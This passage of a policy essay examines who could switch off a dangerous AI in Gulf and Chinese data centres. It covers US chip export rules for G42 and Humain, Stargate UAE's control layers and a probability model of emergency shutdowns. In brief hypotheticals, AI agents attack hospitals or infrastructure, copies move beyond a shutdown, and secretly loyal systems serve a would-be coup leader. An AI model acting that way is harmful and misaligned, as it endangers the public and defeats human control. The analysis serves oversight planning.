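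The UAE and Saudi Arabia also have fewer people who could refuse a shutdown order. A Chinese company can sometimes use disagreements between ministries or provinces to delay, as Bitcoin miners did when they found local officials willing to protect them. Peng Xiao would find it much harder to use another official against Tahnoon, who represents both the owner and the security services. The president could overrule Tahnoon in the UAE, while in Saudi Arabia only the king formally outranks the crown prince. An engineer in either country could stall or claim that a shutdown was technically impossible, but would take a large personal risk.

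Depending on one man also has drawbacks, because he may be asleep, abroad or badly informed, and his subordinates may not dare to switch off his most prestigious company without asking him. The Chinese Communist Party has offices, deputies and members inside companies that can pass on a warning when a leader is unavailable. Tahnoon and the crown prince surely have deputies too, but it is not publicly known whether any of them may order a shutdown alone.

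The bigger problem is that the leader may hear the warning and decide to keep the AI running. The Cyberspace Administration of China does not own Alibaba, so its officials can order a shutdown without hurting a company that their own boss chairs. If SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, thought that Humain had to shut down a dangerous model, he would need to persuade the crown prince, who chairs both SDAIA and Humain. Alghamdi could hardly fine the company or send inspectors over the crown prince's objection, and a Saudi court would be very unlikely to help him.

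## The American hold on Gulf data centres

The US government is the outsider best placed to pressure G42 or Humain, because both companies need American chips to grow. Since 2024, G42 has made security promises and agreed to let American officials see how it uses its chips, and it may soon change its ownership. None of this lets those officials directly shut down data centres in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh. They could act fastest against machines that American companies run there, by calling those companies.

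### What G42 agreed to

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a board seat, after G42 had removed Huawei equipment and moved work onto Azure, Microsoft's cloud, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026). The deal is underpinned by an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which sets binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. It is hard to tell who could enforce these standards, because Microsoft described a binding agreement with the US and UAE governments, while the embassy mentions only "close consultation" with them. TNW reports that Microsoft got the right to audit how G42 used the technology. An audit could reveal a breach, but neither Microsoft's description of the agreement nor the embassy's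 mentions a right to shut anything down.

The move to Azure probably matters more in an emergency than the agreement, because Microsoft's engineers run Azure's control plane and can cut off a customer in another country. Microsoft did something similar in July 2025, when it suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the company. It restored them about a week later, after Nayara sued. Cutting off G42 would be a much bigger step for Microsoft, which owns part of the company, and would not affect anything on G42's own cloud.

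The US government also controlled the supply of chips. In November 2025 it let G42 and Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GB300 chips, according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". In January 2026 the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, called these requirements a vague mandate and urged Commerce to publish them. Because they were unpublished, outsiders couldn't tell whether the requirements covered emergencies.

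The approvals were small compared with what the companies wanted. The Middle East Institute estimates that a gigawatt of computing takes about 500,000 chips, so the 35,000 approved would fill roughly 70 megawatts. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year and Humain had talked of 600,000 over three years, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). To get more, both companies would have had to keep applying to the Commerce Department, which could have added conditions each time. Delivery was also slow. In May 2026, the UAE's ambassador confirmed that a first batch of chips had arrived.

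By February 2026 G42 was also building a monitoring system called the "common operating picture". Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told a congressional hearing that it would let American policymakers confirm that nobody was using G42's clusters in breach of export rules. The embassy says the system uses cryptography to track every workload and every token (a small piece of the text a language model processes), and gives US partners a real-time view of American AI chips in the UAE.

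These claims come from the UAE and from an American official who praised the project, and there is no public independent test of the system. The embassy calls it a pilot. Helberg called it voluntary, so G42 could presumably stop sharing the data.

The system is meant to catch unauthorised users. If an authorised customer's AI began attacking banks, the system might show only that the customer was using chips it was entitled to use, even if it works as described. Officials who already knew about the attack could use the data to find the right cluster, but they would still have to ask G42 to stop it.

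### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department stopped requiring licences for many of the UAE's purchases of advanced chips. The text, in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, exempts three groups:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces.
- G42 and its cloud company, Core42.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries.

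The buyer, the final recipient and every end user must all be on the list, as Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) point out in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*.

Most state-owned companies still need a licence, because the exemption for government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations or government contractors. Commerce gives no explicit reason for this in the rule, but it says it will assess commercial companies case by case, based on their compliance record and American security interests. A general exemption for state-owned companies would have bypassed that check. The Commerce Secretary should decide each application within 30 days and must consult the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. MGX, the Abu Dhabi AI investor, still needs licences, but Commerce intends to review its applications favourably.

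Companies on the list must still follow the rules on who may use the chips and for what. The July rule lifted some restrictions on missile-related uses in the UAE but kept the other end-use controls. For example, G42 still needs a licence to obtain advanced chips for a company headquartered in China. BIS, the Commerce agency that controls exports, now says this requirement has always applied when a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable.

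The November 2026 rule on remote access also requires G42 to get a licence before giving Chinese companies more than the threshold amount of computing, and G42's place on the July list does not exempt it, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). If a data centre doesn't provide enough information about its customers, its chip supplier has to presume that it needs a licence. That gives G42 a commercial reason to keep good customer records, which could save time in an emergency. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS also threatens to downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion, so the UAE could lose what it gained in July.

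All these rules govern who gets chips and who may use them. They do not require a data centre to switch off an AI that is attacking someone.

### Does G42 have to become American?

The introduction to the July rule says that if G42 and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they will have to apply again to stay on the list. But a note in the list itself says that their approval expires automatically that day unless BIS gives notice, and it does not mention their becoming U.S. companies. G42 might therefore need a notice from BIS even after a sale.

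Export-control experts told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a clause and did not know how G42 could satisfy it. G42 might only have to incorporate in a US state, or it might have to sell a majority of its shares to Americans. It could also put its most sensitive operations in a separate unit under American control, with its own board.

In July the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was thinking of selling some shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين*. In September Bloomberg reported exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to TNW. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. Bloomberg's anonymous sources said G42 had made no final decision. In early November G42 told EnterpriseAM that it already had substantial American ties and would comply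 with all applicable requirements, but it would not discuss its corporate plans. It had not announced a sale by early December 2026.

The threat behind the deadline is weaker than it looks. If G42 lost its place on the list, it could still apply for individual licences, and BIS would review most applications for the UAE with a presumption of approval under the November rule. G42 also had about four months of licence-free buying left in early December, so it could stock up before the deadline if Nvidia had chips to sell. EnterpriseAM notes that the UAE has leverage too, because it has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, hosts American bases and owns stakes in leading American AI developers.

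American ownership may help G42 less than TNW suggests. TNW argues that it would be attractive to G42 because, unlike a temporary exemption, it would not need renewing. But the Commerce Department wrote the list and can change it, and American ownership would not exempt G42 from the end-use controls.

### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia has no equivalent of the July list, so Humain still needs licences for advanced chips and faces no demand to become American. Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025, according to Just Security. Its target of 3 gigawatts by 2030 would take about 1.5 million chips at the Middle East Institute's rate of chips per gigawatt. That is over 40 times the number Commerce approved in November 2025.

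The US government therefore has more influence over Humain's growth than over G42's. It can attach new conditions to each licence or delay its decision. Just Security doubts that a rule favouring the UAE over Saudi Arabia and Israel can last, because both will probably ask for the same treatment. In an emergency the difference between the two Gulf countries would be small. American officials who wanted to stop a model that Humain ran itself would have to call the crown prince, as they would Sheikh Tahnoon for one run by G42.

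### Stargate UAE, layer by layer

Stargate UAE is a planned 1-gigawatt cluster on a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in January 2026 that the company's first chip deliveries would bring the initial 200 megawatts online. When the partners announced the project in May 2025, they said that G42 would build it and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. The detailed division of duties is not public, so the table below is inferred from those roles.

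| Layer | Who could probably stop it | Who could give the order | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | The utility for the mains, G42's site staff for the backup supply | Abu Dhabi's government or G42 | Within an hour, if both act |
| Building | G42's site staff, the police or the fire service | Abu Dhabi's government or G42 | Within an hour for a whole hall, longer for particular servers |
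| Control plane | Oracle's engineers | Oracle, perhaps under US pressure | Minutes, once an engineer agrees |
| Tenant workloads | OpenAI's engineers | OpenAI, perhaps under US pressure | Minutes to an hour |
| Chip supply | Nvidia and the companies that ship its servers | The Commerce Department | Days to stop deliveries, months or years to affect running machines |

Abu Dhabi could turn off the whole site, while OpenAI and Oracle could turn off one model and leave the rest running. If everyone agreed to shut down a model, OpenAI would withdraw it first, and site staff would cut the power only if that failed.

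#### Washington wants a shutdown and Abu Dhabi objects

If an OpenAI model at Stargate UAE started attacking American hospitals while Emirati ministries depended on it, American officials would ask OpenAI to withdraw it, and OpenAI could do so without asking anyone in the UAE. The officials' legal powers would be as uncertain as they are in the United States, but OpenAI would have its own reasons to agree.

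Abu Dhabi could try to prevent a remote shutdown by cutting the site's outside network lines, which would block remote commands and leave the machines running. It would have to do so before OpenAI acted, and would need another way to connect the ministries to the site. The cut would also stop the attack on the hospitals, so Washington might accept it for a while.

If OpenAI shut the model down first, Abu Dhabi would still have the machines but would struggle to restart the model, because it would need the right credentials and a readable copy of the weights. The police could pressure Oracle's local staff, who might have neither.

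Washington's position would be much worse if G42 owned the model and ran it on Core42's cloud. Officials could ask Nvidia to stop deliveries, ask Microsoft's representative on G42's board to intervene, or threaten the UAE's export status, but none of these would stop the attack directly. Tahnoon might give in quickly because he needs next year's chips more than one model. But he might doubt that the United States would punish a major investor and military partner, especially if the evidence of an attack was disputed.

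#### Abu Dhabi wants a shutdown and Washington objects

Abu Dhabi could act even faster. If its officials believed that an AI at Stargate UAE was breaking into the country's desalination plants, Tahnoon could order the site's electricity cut off. Washington could respond by threatening to withhold chips, but American companies could not keep the machines running without electricity. An American objection would be more effective while Abu Dhabi was still deciding.

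Shutting down the site might not stop the attack, though. OpenAI could run the same model in Texas, where Tahnoon has no authority, and its agents might already have moved. Abu Dhabi would then have to disconnect the desalination plants from the internet or persuade OpenAI to act.

Abu Dhabi would also need American help to shut down one customer's workload without shutting down every other workload on the site. Oracle's engineers could do this, but they might refuse if the US government told them to keep the workload running. Abu Dhabi would then have to choose between waiting and turning off the whole site.

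#### If G42 were an American company

American ownership would help Washington most with the AI that G42 runs itself. Officials could send an order to the American owner, and its directors could replace G42's managers or face penalties in the United States. The order would take effect quickly only if some of the people with credentials worked outside the UAE. If an engineer in Abu Dhabi had an American employer telling her to stop a model and her government telling her to leave it on, she would probably obey the government, because its police could arrest her that day.

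Washington's control over G42 would depend heavily on what kind of American company it became. If G42 moved its legal home to Delaware but kept the same owners, managers and engineers, Washington would gain a stronger legal claim but little operational control. A separate American-run unit would be more useful, provided its staff held the logins for G42's cloud. Appointing American directors without those logins would differ from the existing minority stakes only in providing more votes.

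Abu Dhabi could still cut the power, and the police could still enter the building. But Tahnoon might no longer chair the company. He would then have to go through the utility or the police instead of calling his own chief executive, and that could take longer.

American ownership could also drive G42's customers away. The company sells "sovereign AI", which is supposed to let foreign governments use its computing while keeping legal and political control of their work. Andrew Leber, a political scientist, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise" that pitch, because American law lets investigators with a warrant get data from American companies wherever the data is stored. Governments that wanted to avoid American jurisdiction might move their AI to another supplier, and Washington would then have no more control over it than before.

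### Did Washington give away control?

An article in Just Security argues that the administration "handed away" control over compute, possibly one of America's most valuable geopolitical assets, and got little in return. On this view, G42 can now buy huge numbers of chips without the security conditions that the Commerce Department put on earlier shipments, and the US government has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf. The article found no new security commitments from the UAE and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia.

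A company linked to Tahnoon bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the cryptocurrency venture of President Trump's family, months before the first chip approvals. When Democrats raised this at the February hearing, Helberg rejected the implication that the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had, and TNW notes that nobody has made a finding of improper conduct. The purchase is relevant to a shutdown because any threat to G42's chip supply would depend on the president's willingness to carry it out.

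The administration's case for upgrading the UAE's export status is mostly about the alliance. BIS cited the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, its support for American security interests and its promises to protect sensitive technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). In the rule, BIS also cites the UAE's investments in the United States and its role in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. BIS says that the UAE has become a regional leader in controlling exports and that it keeps an export control officer there. Talal Al Kaissi, who has an obvious interest because he runs Core42, disputed what he called inaccurate commentary and argued that the change would strengthen AI security, according to Combs' *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026).

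Both sides are partly right about shutdowns. The July rule did not take away American officials' ability to turn off a chip in Abu Dhabi, because licences never gave them that ability. But officials lost a regular opportunity to demand information and safeguards, and G42's voluntary monitoring system is a weak replacement for conditions that Commerce could enforce by refusing the next shipment. Just Security also warned that the July rule had removed limits on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres in the UAE. The November rule has since restored a limit for large users, though it may not survive a legal challenge.

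The July rule could even increase American control if Microsoft, OpenAI and the other listed companies end up running most of the new machines, because Washington can reach their engineers without going through Tahnoon. But Washington might discourage that outcome. President Trump has recently talked about restricting American companies' data centres abroad, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). It is unclear whether those comments will become policy, but if they do, G42 and Humain could end up running more of the Gulf's AI with their own staff.

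### The Iranian strikes

Iran caused the longest known stoppage of Gulf data centres in 2026, although it neither owned nor hosted them. According to Just Security, Amazon's servers in the UAE and Bahrain were still offline in July after the March strikes on its sites there. That account is probably too sweeping, since some workloads in the UAE survived the attack, but the disruption still lasted much longer than the Commerce Department's 18-day restriction on Fable 5. Iranian missiles hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed.

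Iran could shut down Amazon's machines by attacking the data centres, without a login, a court order or Amazon's cooperation. However, it could not choose which customers lost service. Amazon had to repair the buildings and equipment before it could turn the damaged machines back on. The second attack on Bahrain suggests that an enemy can also prolong a stoppage by making repairs dangerous.

A war could make it harder to deliberately shut down an AI in a data centre that survived. Missiles might cut the network lines that foreign engineers use, and the site's own staff might have left. The machines could keep running on generators while nobody with the right credentials could reach them. Someone could still cut the power by hand, but only if the building was safe to enter.

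Iran's Revolutionary Guards have also threatened Stargate UAE in a video. Satellite images cited in a Just Security article showed construction continuing in July, but the war has made such projects less attractive. The article's economic model assumes a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and annual war insurance costing 0.5% of the investment. Under those assumptions, a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States. If American companies decide to build at home instead, Washington will be able to reach more of their machines without Abu Dhabi's cooperation, but there will be fewer American engineers in the Gulf for it to call on.

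## Does state direction make an emergency shutdown more likely?

A government that directs its AI companies can probably shut down machines faster once its leader decides to. But the leader may decide late or not at all, because officials hide bad news and the state loses something when the machines stop. Most of the evidence for both claims comes from other kinds of emergency.

### Reasons to expect a faster stop

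The political scientist George Tsebelis provides the best general argument that state direction makes a shutdown more likely. In *Veto Players* (2002), he argues that change gets harder as more people have to agree to it and as their preferences diverge. Switching off an AI that is already running is such a change. American officials may need to persuade a developer, a cloud company and eventually a judge, while the Saudi crown prince could decide alone to shut down machines that Humain runs itself.

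However, a leader who can shut down a data centre with one call can restart it just as easily. If his agreement is the only one that counts, he can also prevent a shutdown by withholding it.

Anthropic obeyed the Fable 5 order within hours, so a state's ability to avoid lawsuits helps less than it might seem. State direction would matter more where American officials had no clear statute to cite, because an American company's lawyers might then advise it to wait. Alibaba's lawyers would be unlikely to give that advice.

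Control over power, networks and cloud services gives a state several ways to stop a machine. If officials in China can't reach anyone at the cloud company, they can have the power cut by calling the grid company, whose chairman the Communist Party chose. The closure of Bitcoin mines in Sichuan suggests that this can work within two days, at least when officials know where the machines are.

A state can also absorb large losses. Socialist firms expected the state to rescue them, so they cared less about costs. The economist János Kornai called this expectation a "soft budget constraint". A manager at China Telecom who expects a rescue has less reason to resist a week-long shutdown than a startup founder whose customers may leave for good. But a manager who isn't afraid of losses may also take more risks with the AI beforehand. And if the AI does military work, a subsidy can't make up for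 its absence.

### How bad news gets lost

The main argument against state direction is that the leader may not find out about an emergency in time. In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), Ronald Wintrobe describes a "dictator's dilemma" in which the more people fear a ruler, the less they tell him what they think.

There is good evidence that Chinese officials filter what they report. Jeremy Wallace's *Juking the Stats?* (2016) compares provinces' reported economic growth with their electricity use, which is harder to fake. Reported growth exceeded growth in electricity use by more in years when a province's leadership changed, which is when good numbers most helped officials' careers. Jennifer Pan and Kaiping Chen's *Concealing Corruption* (2018) uses internal reports from a Chinese monitoring agency to show that it systematically kept online complaints of corruption from higher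 officials when the complaints implicated lower officials or their allies. The agency mostly did this by omission, which is harder to catch than a false number.

The start of the Covid-19 pandemic in Wuhan is the best-documented recent case of this kind of failure in an emergency:

- **27 December 2019:** A hospital doctor reported unusual pneumonia cases to the local health authorities.
- **30 December:** Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, warned former classmates in a private chat.
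- **1 January 2020:** Wuhan police announced that they had dealt with eight people for spreading rumours. Two days later they made Li sign a reprimand.
- **6–17 January:** The city and the province held their annual political meetings. For most of this period the city reported no new cases.
- **14 January:** The head of the National Health Commission told provincial officials privately that this was the most serious challenge since SARS in 2003, according to internal documents that the Associated Press obtained.
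- **20 January:** A government expert confirmed on television that the disease spread between people.
- **23 January:** The authorities announced at about 2 a.m. that they would close off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, and did so at 10 a.m.

After SARS, China built a system for hospitals to report infections directly to Beijing, so that local officials could not hide them. The New York Times reported in March 2020 that hospitals had instead deferred to local health officials, who kept Covid-19 cases out of the system. Wuhan's mayor said on state television that he had needed authorisation to release information. Once the central leadership acted, it locked down Wuhan within hours, a step few democracies would have attempted, but the order came more than three weeks after the first warning. Lai and colleagues (2020) estimated in a modelling study in *Nature* that the same measures three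 weeks earlier would have cut China's cases by 95%.

The central government shares the blame with local officials, because it waited six days after its private warning before telling the public. Democracies also reacted slowly in early 2020, even after seeing what had happened in China. A defender of state direction could add that software can send an alert without asking a frightened manager. Such alerts would help, but the disease reporting system was supposed to do much the same thing, and it still relied on people to enter the cases. Someone at an AI company will likewise have to decide whether an alert is a false alarm.

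### Leaders who don't want to stop

Even a well-informed leader may want the AI to keep running. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. In the model, each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions, and the danger grows with the number of teams and the hostility between them. A shutdown is a precaution that gives a rival time to catch up. A state that owns its leading developer has both the developer's commercial reasons to keep the AI running and its own strategic ones.

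Governments that don't direct their AI companies also want to win the AI race. President Trump said in Shenzhen in November 2026 that the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. But his administration had stopped Anthropic's best models five months earlier. It probably found this easier because Anthropic would bear most of the cost. Sheikh Tahnoon would have to impose the same cost on a company he chairs.

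Outsiders also have less power over a state-directed company. A journalist, a court or an opposition politician can embarrass an American company or its regulator into acting, but has far less influence in Beijing or Abu Dhabi. Foreigners can sometimes apply the pressure instead. On 28 April 1986, two days after the Chernobyl reactor exploded, workers at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant detected the fallout, and the Soviet government admitted the accident that evening. But the Swedes could force only an admission, and they could do that only because the wind had carried fallout to Sweden.

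Another danger is that whoever controls the top of the chain of command controls everything below it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson and colleagues at the research organisation Forethought argue that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power because it would no longer need soldiers and officials to cooperate. They worry about AI systems that are openly or secretly loyal to one leader, and about leaders who keep the most powerful systems for themselves. Today an engineer can refuse to restart a dangerous model. If AI systems ran the data centre, a leader, or an intruder using the leader's account, might be able to restart it without her.

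Davidson and colleagues apply this argument to the heads of AI companies as well as heads of state, so it does not clearly favour private control. A government with strong control over its companies could stop a chief executive from using AI to take power. The worst case is when the person trying to take power already runs both the government and the company.

### Do companies hide bad news too?

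Company employees also withhold concerns from their superiors. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for a study published in 2003, and 85% said that at least once they had felt unable to raise an important concern with their bosses. The sample is small, but the finding is not surprising, because employees, like state officials, depend on their superiors for promotion.

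Silence about a known fault can have serious consequences, as it did at General Motors. Some of its cars had an ignition switch that could slip out of position, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. Engineers knew about the switch for about a decade before the company began a recall in February 2014, a far longer silence than Wuhan's. GM's compensation fund eventually linked 124 deaths to the switch. The company's investigator, Anton Valukas, described a "GM nod", in which everyone in a meeting agreed on a plan and nobody carried it out.

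People outside GM helped to end the concealment. A family sued over their daughter's death, and an engineer working for their lawyer found that GM had quietly changed the switch without changing its part number. Nobody in Wuhan could have used a court this way. This is probably the most important difference between the two systems. Subordinates hide things in both, but outsiders are more likely to find out when the government doesn't own the company.

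That check is weaker for AI than for cars, because anyone can take a switch apart, but few outsiders can see an unreleased model. Until 2024 OpenAI also had departing employees sign agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticised the company. The White House Accord might help by giving employees someone else to tell about problems. Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul* reports that the companies that signed it have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. An independent board committee at each company should review its compliance by 31 January 2027. However, the companies will choose and pay the auditors.

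China's private AI companies may combine the drawbacks of private and state control, because a manager can hide an incident from provincial officials, and officials who are told can hide it from Beijing. If the manager and the officials each report incidents 80% of the time, Beijing learns of only 64% of them.

### A simple model of a shutdown

A shutdown requires four steps. Somebody has to detect the danger, an honest report has to reach a person who can order a stop, that person has to give the order, and every site has to obey. The chance that the whole thing works is the product of the four probabilities:

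P(shutdown) = P(detection) × P(honest report) × P(order) × P(obedience at every site)

Each probability is conditional on the steps before it. P(order), for example, is the chance that someone who has received an honest report orders a stop, so a case in which a leader never heard about a danger provides no evidence about P(order). The delay is the sum of the time each step takes.

The numbers below are invented and based on three assumptions: both systems detect danger equally well, the state-directed system is better at giving orders and getting them obeyed, and its officials often hide or delay reports.

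| Step | Arm's-length system | State-directed system |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 80%, 2 hours | 80%, 2 hours |
| Honest report | 80%, 1 hour | 40%, 36 hours |
| Order | 70%, 24 hours | 90%, 1 hour |
| Obedience at every site | 80%, 3 hours | 95%, 1 hour |
| **Whole shutdown** | **36%, 30 hours** | **27%, 40 hours** |

The state-directed system does worse here because its officials report less honestly and quickly than the company does, even though it is better at the two steps people usually associate with a powerful government. If its officials matched the company's reporting, the system would succeed 55% of the time and take 5 hours. The state-directed system stays ahead as long as the chance of an honest report is above about 52%.

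A reluctant leader can also reverse the ranking. Suppose officials report honestly in both systems, but the leader owns the AI and doesn't want to lose a race. The state-directed system becomes the less likely of the two to shut down once the chance that he orders a stop drops below about 59%. In China, reporting is probably the bigger worry, because a warning has to pass through so many officials. In the Gulf, the reporting chain is short, and the leader's own interests matter more.

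Speed could matter more than the overall probability of a shutdown. If an attack did all its damage in six hours, only the state-directed system with honest reports would be likely to stop it in time. The arm's-length system is slow in this example because I assumed the government and the company would argue for a day. A developer that decided to stop on its own could skip most of that delay.

The model leaves out that an arm's-length system may have more than one route to a stop, such as Amazon's warning about Fable 5. If two routes depend on the same detection but are otherwise independent, and each has the arm's-length numbers above, the chance that at least one works is 56%, about the same as for the state-directed system with honest reports. A state can also create extra routes through party committees and regulators, but these all tend to end at the same leader.

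It also becomes much less likely that every site will obey as the number of sites grows. If each site independently has a 99% chance of obeying, the chance that all of them obey is 82% for 20 sites and 37% for 100. Strong authority over named data centres is therefore weak evidence that a state could find and stop every hidden copy of a model.

### Stopping the wrong thing

A government that can easily shut down a dangerous AI can also shut down one that is merely inconvenient. Access Now, a digital rights group, counted at least 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, many of them during protests, conflicts or exams. In January 2011, during the uprising against President Mubarak, the Egyptian government ordered a shutdown of the country's internet that lasted about five days. Private companies, including Vodafone, carried out the order. Private ownership offered little protection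 because the government had a clear legal power, and Vodafone said that Egyptian law obliged it to comply.

A government would be tempted to shut down an AI model that millions of people use for news and advice. China's clearest grounds for closing a chatbot already concern its content. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that the United States has this problem too, but Anthropic could go to court and keep selling Claude to other customers in the meantime.

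Safeguards against a wrongful shutdown usually make a rightful one less likely. Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz analysed a similar trade-off in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), which compares organisations where any one manager can approve a project with organisations where several must agree. As another invented example, take two officials who would each order a stop in 80% of real emergencies and 10% of false alarms, and who judge independently:

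| Rule | Real emergencies stopped | False alarms that cause a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Either official may order a stop | 96% | 19% |
| Both must agree | 64% | 1% |

One compromise would let either official order a shutdown of a few hours but require both to agree to extend it. That would work poorly where both officials answer to the same person, because they would probably make the same mistake. In the Gulf, one person may hold both jobs.

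Wrongful shutdowns could also weaken the response to a real emergency. Engineers who have seen several shutdowns ordered for political reasons may assume the next one is political too, and customers may keep hidden backups so that no official can cut them off.

### What Washington and Beijing can learn about each other

Suppose AI agents running in China attack American hospitals. Beijing says it has ordered them stopped, but the attack continues for another day. American officials can't tell whether the order failed, whether anyone gave it, or whether the attack was deliberate. They might want to offer help if the order failed and retaliate if the attack was deliberate. Swedish officials could infer from fallout that a reactor had burned at Chernobyl, but malicious network traffic does not show whether a government intended the attack.

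Foreigners can observe some parts of a country's power to shut down AI. They can read its laws, see when a public chatbot goes offline and notice when a region loses its internet connection. They may also be able to detect by satellite whether a large data centre is still giving off heat. But they could not tell from any of this whether a developer was still using the chatbot's model internally or had kept a copy. It would be even harder to learn whether officials report honestly, since the country's own leader may not know.

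One government could prove more by switching off a named cluster at an agreed time while the other watched. This would demonstrate operational control over that cluster, but it would not test detection or reporting because officials would know about the drill in advance. Neither government is likely to explain exactly who holds which credentials, because an attacker could use that information.

The danger also rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities, according to the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. A team may be reassured to know that a rival can stop its AI, but it has a reason to hurry if it knows the rival is only a month behind. It may be hard to share the first kind of information without the second, since safety test results also indicate how capable a model is.

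#### The incident channel

The US and Chinese governments have started to discuss some of this. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York and left chip export controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The governments held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

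During Xi Jinping's state visit later that week, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold another dialogue in November, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. The official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the Chinese one uses "AI". The quoted passages do not define an incident or specify who will answer a call.

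华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out what China and the US should settle in their November AI talks. The two sides would define what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control. They would also decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if one side fails to report. A deadline would let each government tell when a warning was late. The commentary does not propose that either side show it can stop a model.

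Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the newspaper that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

The channel had produced little in public by early December. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but the two leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent later said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA notes that no written statement included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither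 government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The next AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but no public report had confirmed by 4 December that it took place.

Holding the AI dialogue within the trade talks puts senior officials, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, in charge of it, but also makes it easy to mix safety with commercial disputes. The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* reports that when the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, China's commerce ministry objected and urged Washington to make full use of the AI dialogue. Officials might respond more slowly to a warning about runaway agents if they suspected it was a negotiating tactic.

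Military hotlines are a discouraging precedent. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon immediately asked for a call with China's defence minister, and Beijing declined. Contacts have since improved. Defence officials held two days of talks on crisis communications in Washington in early November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), but a memorandum on preventing accidents was progressing slowly. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Regular contact would at least help each side learn who answers the phone and whether that person can get a response from someone with authority.

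Each government might learn more from rules for developers than from a hotline. A hotline can only pass on what a government already knows, so if a manager in Hangzhou hides an incident from Beijing, Beijing cannot warn Washington about it. Gilad Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, suggests that China and the United States should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If those duties included a shutdown test, each side could ask to see the results.
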